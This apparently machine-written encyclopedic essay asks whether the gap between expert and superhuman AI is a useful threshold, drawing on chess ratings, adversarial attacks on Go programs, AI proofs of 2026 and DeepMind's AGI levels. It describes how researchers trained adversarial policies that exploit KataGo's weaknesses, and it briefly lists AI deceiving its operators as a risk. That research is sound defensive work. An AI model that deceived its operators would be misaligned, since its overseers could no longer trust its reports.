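# Whether the Gap Between Expert and Superhuman Performance Is a Useful Threshold for Transformative AI

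## What transformative AI means and how people are used as the measure

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition specifies the AI's consequences but not its abilities or whether it resembles a human mind. Forecasters, AI companies and lawmakers usually want to identify transformative AI before those consequences arrive, so they look for a threshold in what AI can do. Many of them define the threshold by comparison with people, such as matching an expert, outperforming the best expert, or far exceeding either. A threshold based on the performance of people skilled in the task is an expert-relative threshold. Its usefulness depends a good deal on whose performance sets it and on how long an ability takes to have effects once it exists.

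### Defining AI by its effects

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) applied it to AI that precipitates a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this definition leaves a great deal to judgment, and added a longer one with three alternatives. The first is AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some technology that later becomes the main driver of such a transition. The second is AI that could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, for about what people cost. The third is surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that drives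 the transition itself. The first two compare AI with people but the third does not, which fits Karnofsky's view that AI could change the world through a few fields while lacking many human abilities.

Other writers have used "transformative" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some authors used it for AI already on the market and others for change on the scale of electricity. They proposed keeping "transformative" for change on the scale of electricity and using "radically transformative" for anything like the industrial revolution. In their scheme, a change can be general, fundamental or extreme without being all three. Nuclear weapons, for example, suddenly and permanently changed how great powers weigh going to war with each other, but affected fewer parts of life than electricity did. Open Philanthropy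 published a separate note to stress that it uses the term for extremely large changes. Thresholds for transformative AI concern changes of that size, which have very few precedents to learn from.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes one kind of AI that could be transformative on its own. PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is a system or collection of systems that can do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky argues that progress is now limited because new ideas need human minds, and the number of minds grows slowly. PASTA systems could make copies of themselves and run them at different speeds. If they were also as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, more systems would produce more ideas, which would lead to still more systems.

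AI could set off this loop by matching people at every step, without beating the best scientist. According to Karnofsky, the computers of 2021 had not set it off because they could not do all of the steps, so innovation still had to wait for humans. This requirement is demanding, since a laboratory where AI does nine-tenths of the work is still held up by the tenth that people must do. But it depends mainly on how much of the work AI can do, and only secondarily on how well AI does each part.

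A definition of transformative AI based on its effects is hard to act on because nobody can confirm that it applies until the effects occur. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, Hernández (2025), a lawyer, makes this point about proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Such a ban could not be applied until the harm had occurred, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Hernández prefers the approach of nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The analogy is a little weak because no law links a test score to an industrial revolution the way physics links a quantity of plutonium to a bomb.

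In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky illustrated the same need with a pan of water. At 150° Fahrenheit the water is not bubbling, but a thermometer shows how far it is from boiling at 212°. The obvious equivalent for AI would be a scale of capability, but Karnofsky doubted that one exists, because experts would fiercely debate any choice of scale. He had often seen one AI researcher call a new result huge while another called it minor.

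### Which people set the line

No instrument measures AI capability the way a thermometer measures temperature, so AI is usually compared with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at about the level of a person. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people, or than large groups of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks. The word "person" is imprecise. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask "compared to which humans?", and the literature has at least four answers.

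The lowest standard is the performance of a typical adult. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a slightly higher standard, that of a well-educated individual, and explicitly excludes the combined skills of all such individuals.

Practitioners, the people who do a job for a living, are a harder standard for machines to meet. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked researchers about machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. "Typical human" only makes sense here as a typical member of each profession, because a typical human cannot perform surgery.

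Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) include a still harder standard among the definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. "Top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Genewein and colleagues set the highest bar, reserving the term "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

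Authors switch between these groups, sometimes within one document. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) puts "human-competitive" AI at the level of a typical professional in its text and an average human in its table. An earlier report by RAND and the Centre for Future Generations (2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work but does not specify which humans. The choice affects decisions. Sarma and colleagues report that in RAND's 2024 wargames on AGI, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition they had in mind and the lead time they thought they had.

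Aguirre doubts that any single "human level" exists, since people differ enormously in how well they do any kind of cognitive work. A single AI system can also be far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

On a single task, expert level is below superhuman level, which means better than the best person at that task, and the gap is the range between them. Across all tasks, a system that is only expert at each one could still be superhuman overall, because no individual is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level, and no higher, on a broad set of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, and say that it would arguably already count as a form of superintelligence.

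Expert performance also improves with better tools and textbooks, so a threshold based on it keeps rising. In the extreme case, a group of experts could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then letting it do the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by allowing their hypothetical experts only the technology of 2010. Any threshold defined relative to experts needs a similar rule about dates and tools.

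### Three readings of the threshold

People who ask whether the gap between expert and superhuman performance is a useful threshold may mean different things. Some mean that AI becomes transformative when it reaches expert level. PASTA supports this reading, and so do ordinary hiring decisions. An employer can replace a specialist once AI does the job equally well for no more money, even if the AI doesn't outperform the best specialist in the world.

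Others set the threshold at surpassing the best human expert. Beyond that point, AI can produce work that no person could have produced, rather than only adding to the supply of skills people already have. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, call AGI a flawed goal. They value superhuman performance in important fields above human-level performance in every field, and want AI that specialises and can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do.

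It is also possible to treat the distance itself as the thing to measure. The philosopher David Chalmers did so loosely, in a definition that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints: superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody has a unit for this. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers one, a standardised margin between an AI system and a team of experts on a family of tasks:

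*m* = (*A* − *H*) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *A* and *H* are the average scores of the AI and the experts, *n* is the number of tasks, and *s* is the standard deviation of the AI's lead across tasks. The AI clears a family of tasks when *m* reaches a set value, such as 2. To count as superintelligent, the AI must clear every family and show sustained self-improvement.

The formula is a flawed measure of distance. Suppose the AI leads by 1 point on average and *s* is 10 points. With 100 tasks, *m* is 1 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, *m* is 2 and the same AI passes with the same lead. This happens because *m* measures how sure one can be that the AI is ahead, and a longer test increases that certainty without increasing the lead. A margin of this kind is therefore closer to the second reading, passing the best people, than to a measure of the gap.

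### From capability to transformation

All three readings concern what AI can do, but its effects on society may take much longer to appear. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* begins when people build the ability into widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation* begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

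The effects of an AI ability could arrive years after the ability itself, without any further gain in capability. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. A developer may also hold a system back for legal or strategic reasons, and a high price can delay its use further. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

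The lag may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Software reaches users almost at once through the cloud. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch and that sufficiently capable systems might help deploy themselves. But user numbers are weak evidence of a short lag, because they measure deployment rather than transformation. Aguirre observed in March 2025 that human-competitive AI had come into use relatively smoothly, with most people treating it as a smart but limited temp worker. Convergence Analysis, a research group that also separates the date of development from the date of transformation, thinks the interval could be short if the AI consists of agents that act on their own. The pace would then depend more on the agents' goals and abilities than on adoption by users.

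An AI system with dangerous abilities can cause harm before many people use it, and so before it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues would therefore base safety and security measures on capability, while labour and education policy can wait for observed economic effects. For safety, a capability threshold is the right kind to use, even if a new industrial revolution comes decades after it is crossed.

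### Four tests for a threshold

A threshold in AI capability is useful to the extent that it passes four tests. The first is that someone can measure it at reasonable cost, using a comparison group whose members take part or have left a record. This is hard for broad abilities. Benchmarks can measure performance on narrow tasks, but Sarma and colleagues caution that the real-world capabilities of greatest concern may be difficult to verify in a laboratory.

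Judges also have to agree that AI has crossed the threshold. They may accept a score but dispute what it measures. Sarma et al. report that even colleagues with similar training and the same evidence often disagree widely about how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

The threshold has to give warning, so AI must cross it early enough for people to act, and those who should act must know it has been crossed. Karnofsky was not confident that people would see powerful AI coming long before it arrived. If AI systems match the abilities of larger and larger brains, from insects through mice and monkeys to humans, there might be few signs of an ability to do science until very late in that progression.

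Finally, crossing the threshold has to predict large effects. A threshold can fail here if AI crosses it without much happening, or if AI transforms society without crossing it. Convergence Analysis gives two examples of the second case, a narrow system that revolutionises energy production and a malicious actor who uses AI to design an extremely virulent virus. Genewein and colleagues suggest that there may be a series of transformations across science and technology, in which case a single threshold would come before some of them and after others.

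It is hard to do well on all four at once. A match against the best player of a game is easy to score and hard to dispute, but it may reveal very little about the economy. AI that outperformed the top experts at virtually everything would be far more likely to change the world, but nobody could run all the comparisons, and the warning might come too late to be useful.

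## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines passed the best people

Board games were the first well-documented fields in which machines went from beginner level to playing better than anyone alive. In 2026 AI also produced proofs that the best mathematicians had sought for decades. Chess ratings measure the machines' lead fairly precisely, but that lead has had little effect outside the game. Nobody can quantify AI's lead in mathematics, though its effects may spread much further.

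### From beginner to better than the best

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He reasoned that human brains differ far less from one another than from the brains of other animals, so the step from a dull person to Einstein should be small next to the step from a mouse to a dull person. If so, AI that reaches expert level will be superhuman soon afterwards, and a threshold at expert level gives little warning. Because the width of the human range is disputed, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, collected dates for several tasks. Its *The range of human intelligence* reports that machines usually took decades to get from poor human performance to the best.

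For each task, AI Impacts looked for the year a machine first performed about as well as a human beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best human result the group could find. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses a range from a rating of 800, typical of a beginner, to 2882, the highest any person has reached. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the ranks of Go players. Korzekwa (2020) covers the video game StarCraft, and AI Impacts covers draughts in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and image recognition in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

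| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner level to the top | What counted as the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) | highest rating any person has reached |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | the top-ranked player |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (1956–1994) | a drawn match with the world champion |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 20 years (1998–2018) | one strong professional |
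| Image recognition | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | one trained annotator |

The entries in the last column use different standards, and the one for chess is the strictest. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not show that a player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the best human rating was 2851. The draughts program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley, but it took the title in 1994 after he withdrew with pancreatic cancer following six draws. In 2018 AlphaStar beat a StarCraft professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa adds that the comparison depends on whether the program may issue commands faster than human hands can.

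Image recognition is the outlier, and the estimates for both ends of its human range are weak. The task was to name five categories for a picture, and one correct guess was enough. AI Impacts set beginner level at 81%, the median accuracy of five of its own researchers and their friends, who had no time limit. It set the top at the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators, which a program beat in 2015 with 4.5%. Few people label these pictures, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of practice, and the three years AI took to cross the range may partly reflect a range that was measured too narrowly. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that, despite being called "superhuman", models still did worse than people in real applications that required understanding what was in an image.

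The table gives only the ends of each range, but the usefulness of a threshold at expert level depends on the gap between expert and best, which can be roughly estimated for chess. An average player is rated about 1500, and professional level begins at about 2200. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the best program on the Swedish computer chess list at 1631 in 1984, slightly above the average player. The top program's rating then rose by about 58 points a year for 22 years, to Rybka's 2902. At that pace, programs would take about twelve years to cover the 682 points from professional level to the human record, so anyone watching for expert-level programs would have had about a decade's notice of superhuman ones.

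It is doubtful that other abilities offer as much notice. AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples, including those it knows best, are board games. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) calls the data very convincing but also takes Yudkowsky's argument seriously, and considers ways to reconcile the two. One explanation, from AI Impacts itself, is that harmful mutations enter the genome in every generation, so people with almost the same brain design can differ greatly in ability, much as a machine works worse when random parts are broken. On this account, the spread in human ability is little evidence of how hard it is to build a better machine, so the human range could be wide on many tasks and still take AI developers very little time to cross.

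### What a rating measures

The estimate for chess was possible because chess has ratings. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and converts the difference between two numbers into a prediction. If player A has rating *Ra* and player B has rating *Rb*, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. After a game, A's rating rises if A scored more than *E* and falls if A scored less, so over many games the ratings settle where the predictions fit the results.

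Suppose player A is rated 1400 and player B is rated 2200. The difference of 800 points, divided by 400, is 2, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10²), or about 1%. In a hundred games A can expect about one point, for example from two draws and 98 losses. An 800-point difference gives the same expected score anywhere on the scale, so Elo measures distance as well as order.

In July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, 676 points above the human record, held by Magnus Carlsen. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak could expect about two points from a hundred games against it. His record is 682 points above the lower edge of professional level, so the program was about as far above him as he was above a player at that edge. This comparison is approximate, because the Swedish list rates programs mainly on games against other programs, and its scale may have drifted from the human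 one. Unlike the margin in the Kardashev-style scale, which grows with the length of the test, an Elo gap stays the same size when the players play more games, and only the uncertainty shrinks.

Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the human record. The best programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006 and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020, according to AI Impacts. Programs may also have contributed to the human record, since Carlsen has called AlphaZero a "hero" and commentators saw its style in his play.

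Most work doesn't meet the conditions for a rating. Competitors have to attempt the same task under the same rules, with a result that requires no judgement, and they need enough opponents in common to put everyone on one scale. Surgeons have no opponents, and two policy advisers seldom advise on the same decision. When they do, nobody learns what would have happened if the rejected advice had been followed. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that compared programs with people in five areas, including poker and image classification, had a similar problem. Researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so they couldn't be compared with beginners, and in other areas people and programs differed more in kind than in degree.

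Some tests of AI against working professionals create a contest by asking judges to choose the better of two anonymous pieces of work. Ratings computed from these choices measure what the judges prefer, which is fine while the judges know more than the competitors. Once AI is much better than the judges, they may no longer be able to tell a large lead from a small one, which is when a measure of the gap is supposed to help.

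Even in a competitive game, performance can reach a ceiling. In 2007 computer scientists "weakly solved" draughts, meaning they found a way of playing from the opening position that guarantees at least a draw. No future program, however intelligent, can beat that strategy. Chess has no known ceiling of this kind.

### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Grace relied on this assumption to estimate when Go programs became superhuman. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and in May 2017 it won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Three games are too few to show who is stronger, but in October 2017 a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace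 reasoned that if the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that this reasoning can fail badly. They trained an attacking program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker therefore learned to exploit KataGo's particular errors and did not become a good Go player. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its parameters.

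The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost every one of 1,000 games. They trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

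More search only partly protected KataGo from the attacker. At 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how many continuations a program examines, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of games to the attacker. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of a 50-game sample. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the attacker, so these players cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength.

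People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two defences of their own. First, they alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo against it. Second, they built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. Training against the ring attack protected KataGo from the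 attackers it had already faced but not from newly trained ones. The vision transformer was still vulnerable even to the original ring attack, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Win rate of an attacker trained or retrained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
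| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The vision transformer did no better, losing 78% of its games, according to Scientific American. The attacker that scored 81% used less than 5% of the computing power used for its target. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, which is how all these programs learn. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge.

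*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes that a program strong human players can beat is not superhuman. That seems right if "better than the best person" includes people who have studied the program's weaknesses, though KataGo easily meets the standard if it includes only people playing ordinary good Go. The test is also a little unfair to the program, because the copy being attacked cannot learn between games, whereas a human professional who lost this way once would be unlikely to do so again. But people also use fixed copies of AI systems in practice, so the test resembles real use in this respect.

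A threshold defined relative to experts has to specify whether the AI faces opponents who are trying to make it fail. Average performance probably matters more in finding drugs or designing chips, since no opponent is searching for the system's blind spots. The worst case matters in guarding a computer network or approving payments, where a system far better than every expert on average could still lose to a novice with the right instructions.

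### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics has no ratings, but open problems serve as a different kind of threshold, because solving one means succeeding where everyone who tried before failed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had answered a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, and the proof concerned flows with an external force. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on the same problem, called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

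On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the tightest possible limit on the error in estimates of how many primes lie below a given number. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

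Anthropic followed on 2 December with a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a linear way. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space. The paper shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

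The amount of work people did varied widely across these cases. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who described months of repeated, expert-guided work between Alpöge and Claude. Kakaes contrasted this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. For the invariant subspace problem, Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the paper and the formal proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the human role as reading, confirming and improving the presentation.

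The Riemann proof shows that an expert working with AI can do what no expert had done alone, but it doesn't show how far Claude would have got with a less able guide, or with none. The invariant subspace result is stronger evidence that AI by itself has passed everyone who tried a particular problem. Neither result measures the size of the lead, because a problem is either solved or unsolved, and mathematicians have put much more effort into some problems than others. The machines also started from existing human work. One number theorist told Quanta that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

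AI appears to have advanced faster in mathematics than it did in chess. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced its result on Navier–Stokes, a problem with a million-dollar prize, just three years after describing its models as good at grade-school mathematics. The two announcements do not measure the same skill, and the full history includes earlier decades of work on automated proof. Still, three years looks closer to Yudkowsky's narrow range than to the half-century that chess took. Someone who expected a decade's warning based on the chess record would have had much less.

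### How computers checked the proofs

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper, because written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step. Eight days before the proof came out, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean proofs: whether the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it depends on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step.

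*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers answered all four within about a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, assuming set theory, to be unable to accept a false result.

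Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations they depend on. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted the shorter proof in five hours. The invariant subspace proof passed three kernels. Go Check Yourself also confirmed that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces, the hard case, and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

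People agreed about Claude's proof far more than is usual in most professions. They could establish that it was correct without being as good as Claude or even following its reasoning. If judges must agree on whether an AI has passed a capability threshold, proofs are a better test than chess matches, where people could still argue for years about whether Deep Blue was really stronger than Kasparov.

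Understanding has come much more slowly. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable guide with the help of several AI models. On 22 November it was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. Until recently, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can. De Toffoli and Duede therefore count OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an answer but not yet a solution.

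Their standard would make the threshold harder to apply, since mathematicians may disagree for years about when they understand something. It also combines two questions: whether AI can find proofs that people cannot, and whether people benefit from those proofs. The first is now settled for some famous problems. The second depends partly on the AI's ability to explain the proofs, which is a separate skill from finding them. Relying on the explanation that accompanies a checked proof is also risky. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, so the computer check is not evidence about whether the written argument is right.

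### What changed in chess and what may change in research

People kept playing chess after machines overtook them. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford points out that more people play than ever before and that the world championship between humans draws larger audiences. Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analyse 2.8 million decisions by elite players in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, and argue that AI has improved human play more than it has replaced it. Players now train with programs that would easily beat them. These changes to chess are substantial, but they have affected almost no one who doesn't play.

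Mathematicians have reacted less calmly, partly because many of them work for the sake of the problems. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge describing the Riemann proof as "a loss of a principal guiding light", but also as the dawn of something greater. Tao (2026), one of the most prominent living mathematicians, had raised a more practical concern in early September, that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A famous open problem gives people a reason to invent new methods, and that reason weakens once an answer exists, even if nobody can learn from the answer.

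The volume and speed of results are also changing how mathematicians work. Buzzard noted in November that people had not yet run the full set of Lean tests on many of OpenAI's October results. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours later, he reported that several readers had used AI models to help find problems in the draft. Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had been reading it for months. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks that day's AI-assisted results by how far people have "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last. Understanding proofs may become a larger part of mathematicians'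 work than finding them.

Unlike chess moves, research results can be useful beyond the problem they were meant to solve. Better algorithms make computers cheaper to use, and a method from one branch of mathematics can solve problems in another. Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if AI never improved beyond its 2026 level and only became cheaper. For a few dollars, almost anyone could buy work comparable to the Navier–Stokes proof, have a 500,000-line program moved into a new programming language in under two weeks, or have hundreds of security flaws in an operating system found and patched. They call this "cognitive industrialization". In this scenario, the transformation comes from the falling price of existing abilities, even if the gap between AI and the best experts never grows.

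Famous theorems are a poor guide to such effects. Tao observed that engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, and that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how they do it. AI proofs of problems that had stood for decades matter more as evidence of what else the systems could do than as direct causes of change.

Mukunda doubts that they are good evidence even of that. Mathematics, coding and weather forecasting all have plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right answers, which keep small errors from accumulating. Most valuable problems lack all three. Curing cancer requires experiments on living bodies, which take years to respond, and more intelligence may improve the choice of experiments without shortening them. As a historical example, Mukunda cites the Manhattan Project, which spent only 4% of its money on Los Alamos, where the famous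 physicists worked, and 80% on the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

The objection is a strong one against inferring directly from success with proofs that AI will do as well in medicine or industry. In mathematics, a system can try thousands of arguments and have a computer reject the bad ones, an advantage no hospital can offer. But slow feedback limits human experts too, and an employer comparing AI with a specialist cares which does better under the same conditions.

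AI research falls in between. Much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers, which produce results in hours or weeks, although large training runs take longer and cost a great deal. Mukunda cites a model from the research group Forethought in which fully automated AI research would have a roughly 60% chance of compressing three years of progress into one, even with diminishing returns as software approaches its limits. Karnofsky's feedback loop operates through AI research, so mathematics may be a better guide to whether the loop starts than to how soon its products reach a hospital.

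## Google DeepMind's levels, from competent to superhuman

Chess ratings and unsolved theorems compare AI with people in one field at a time. Judging how near AI is to expert or superhuman performance in general requires a common scale for many fields. One of the most cited attempts at such a scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a set of levels for AI, similar to the standard levels of driving automation for cars.

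"Levels of AGI" reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and draws some principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do, not how it works. It should cover cognitive tasks without requiring physical ones, and it should mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint. It should also be based on capability rather than deployment, so the levels count a system that could do a job even if the law or public opinion keeps anyone from using it.

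### Performance and generality

The scheme rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. A system is rated either "narrow", for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or "general", for a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Level 0 is software without AI, such as a calculator. The table gives the other five levels and the effects that Morris and colleagues associate with general systems at each.

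| Level | Performance | Narrow examples from 2023 | Expected effects of a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | harm from tasks done wrongly |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, filters for abusive comments | possibly rapid change in society |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | economic disruption and lost jobs |
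| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | extreme risks, such as AI deceiving its operators |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | extreme risks, and a large military advantage for the first country to have it |

DeepMind's researchers renamed level 4, originally "virtuoso", in 2025. A general system at level 5 counts as artificial superintelligence under the scheme. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging AGI. These models had reached the competent level at short essays and simple programming, but were still at the emerging level at most other tasks, including mathematics. No public system had reached competent AGI.

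### Which people the percentiles count

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this rule, the levels would mean very little for uncommon skills. Far fewer than 1% of the world's adults speak Finnish, so a program that knew a hundred words of it would be above the 99th percentile of all adults.

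The rule makes "competent" a higher standard than it sounds. Nearly everyone who can perform heart surgery is a heart surgeon, so a competent system would match the median heart surgeon, whom most patients would call an expert. In writing English, a competent system would match the median fluent adult, who is not a professional writer. The gap between competent AI and professional work therefore depends on who counts as having the skill, and Morris and colleagues do not give a general test for deciding that.

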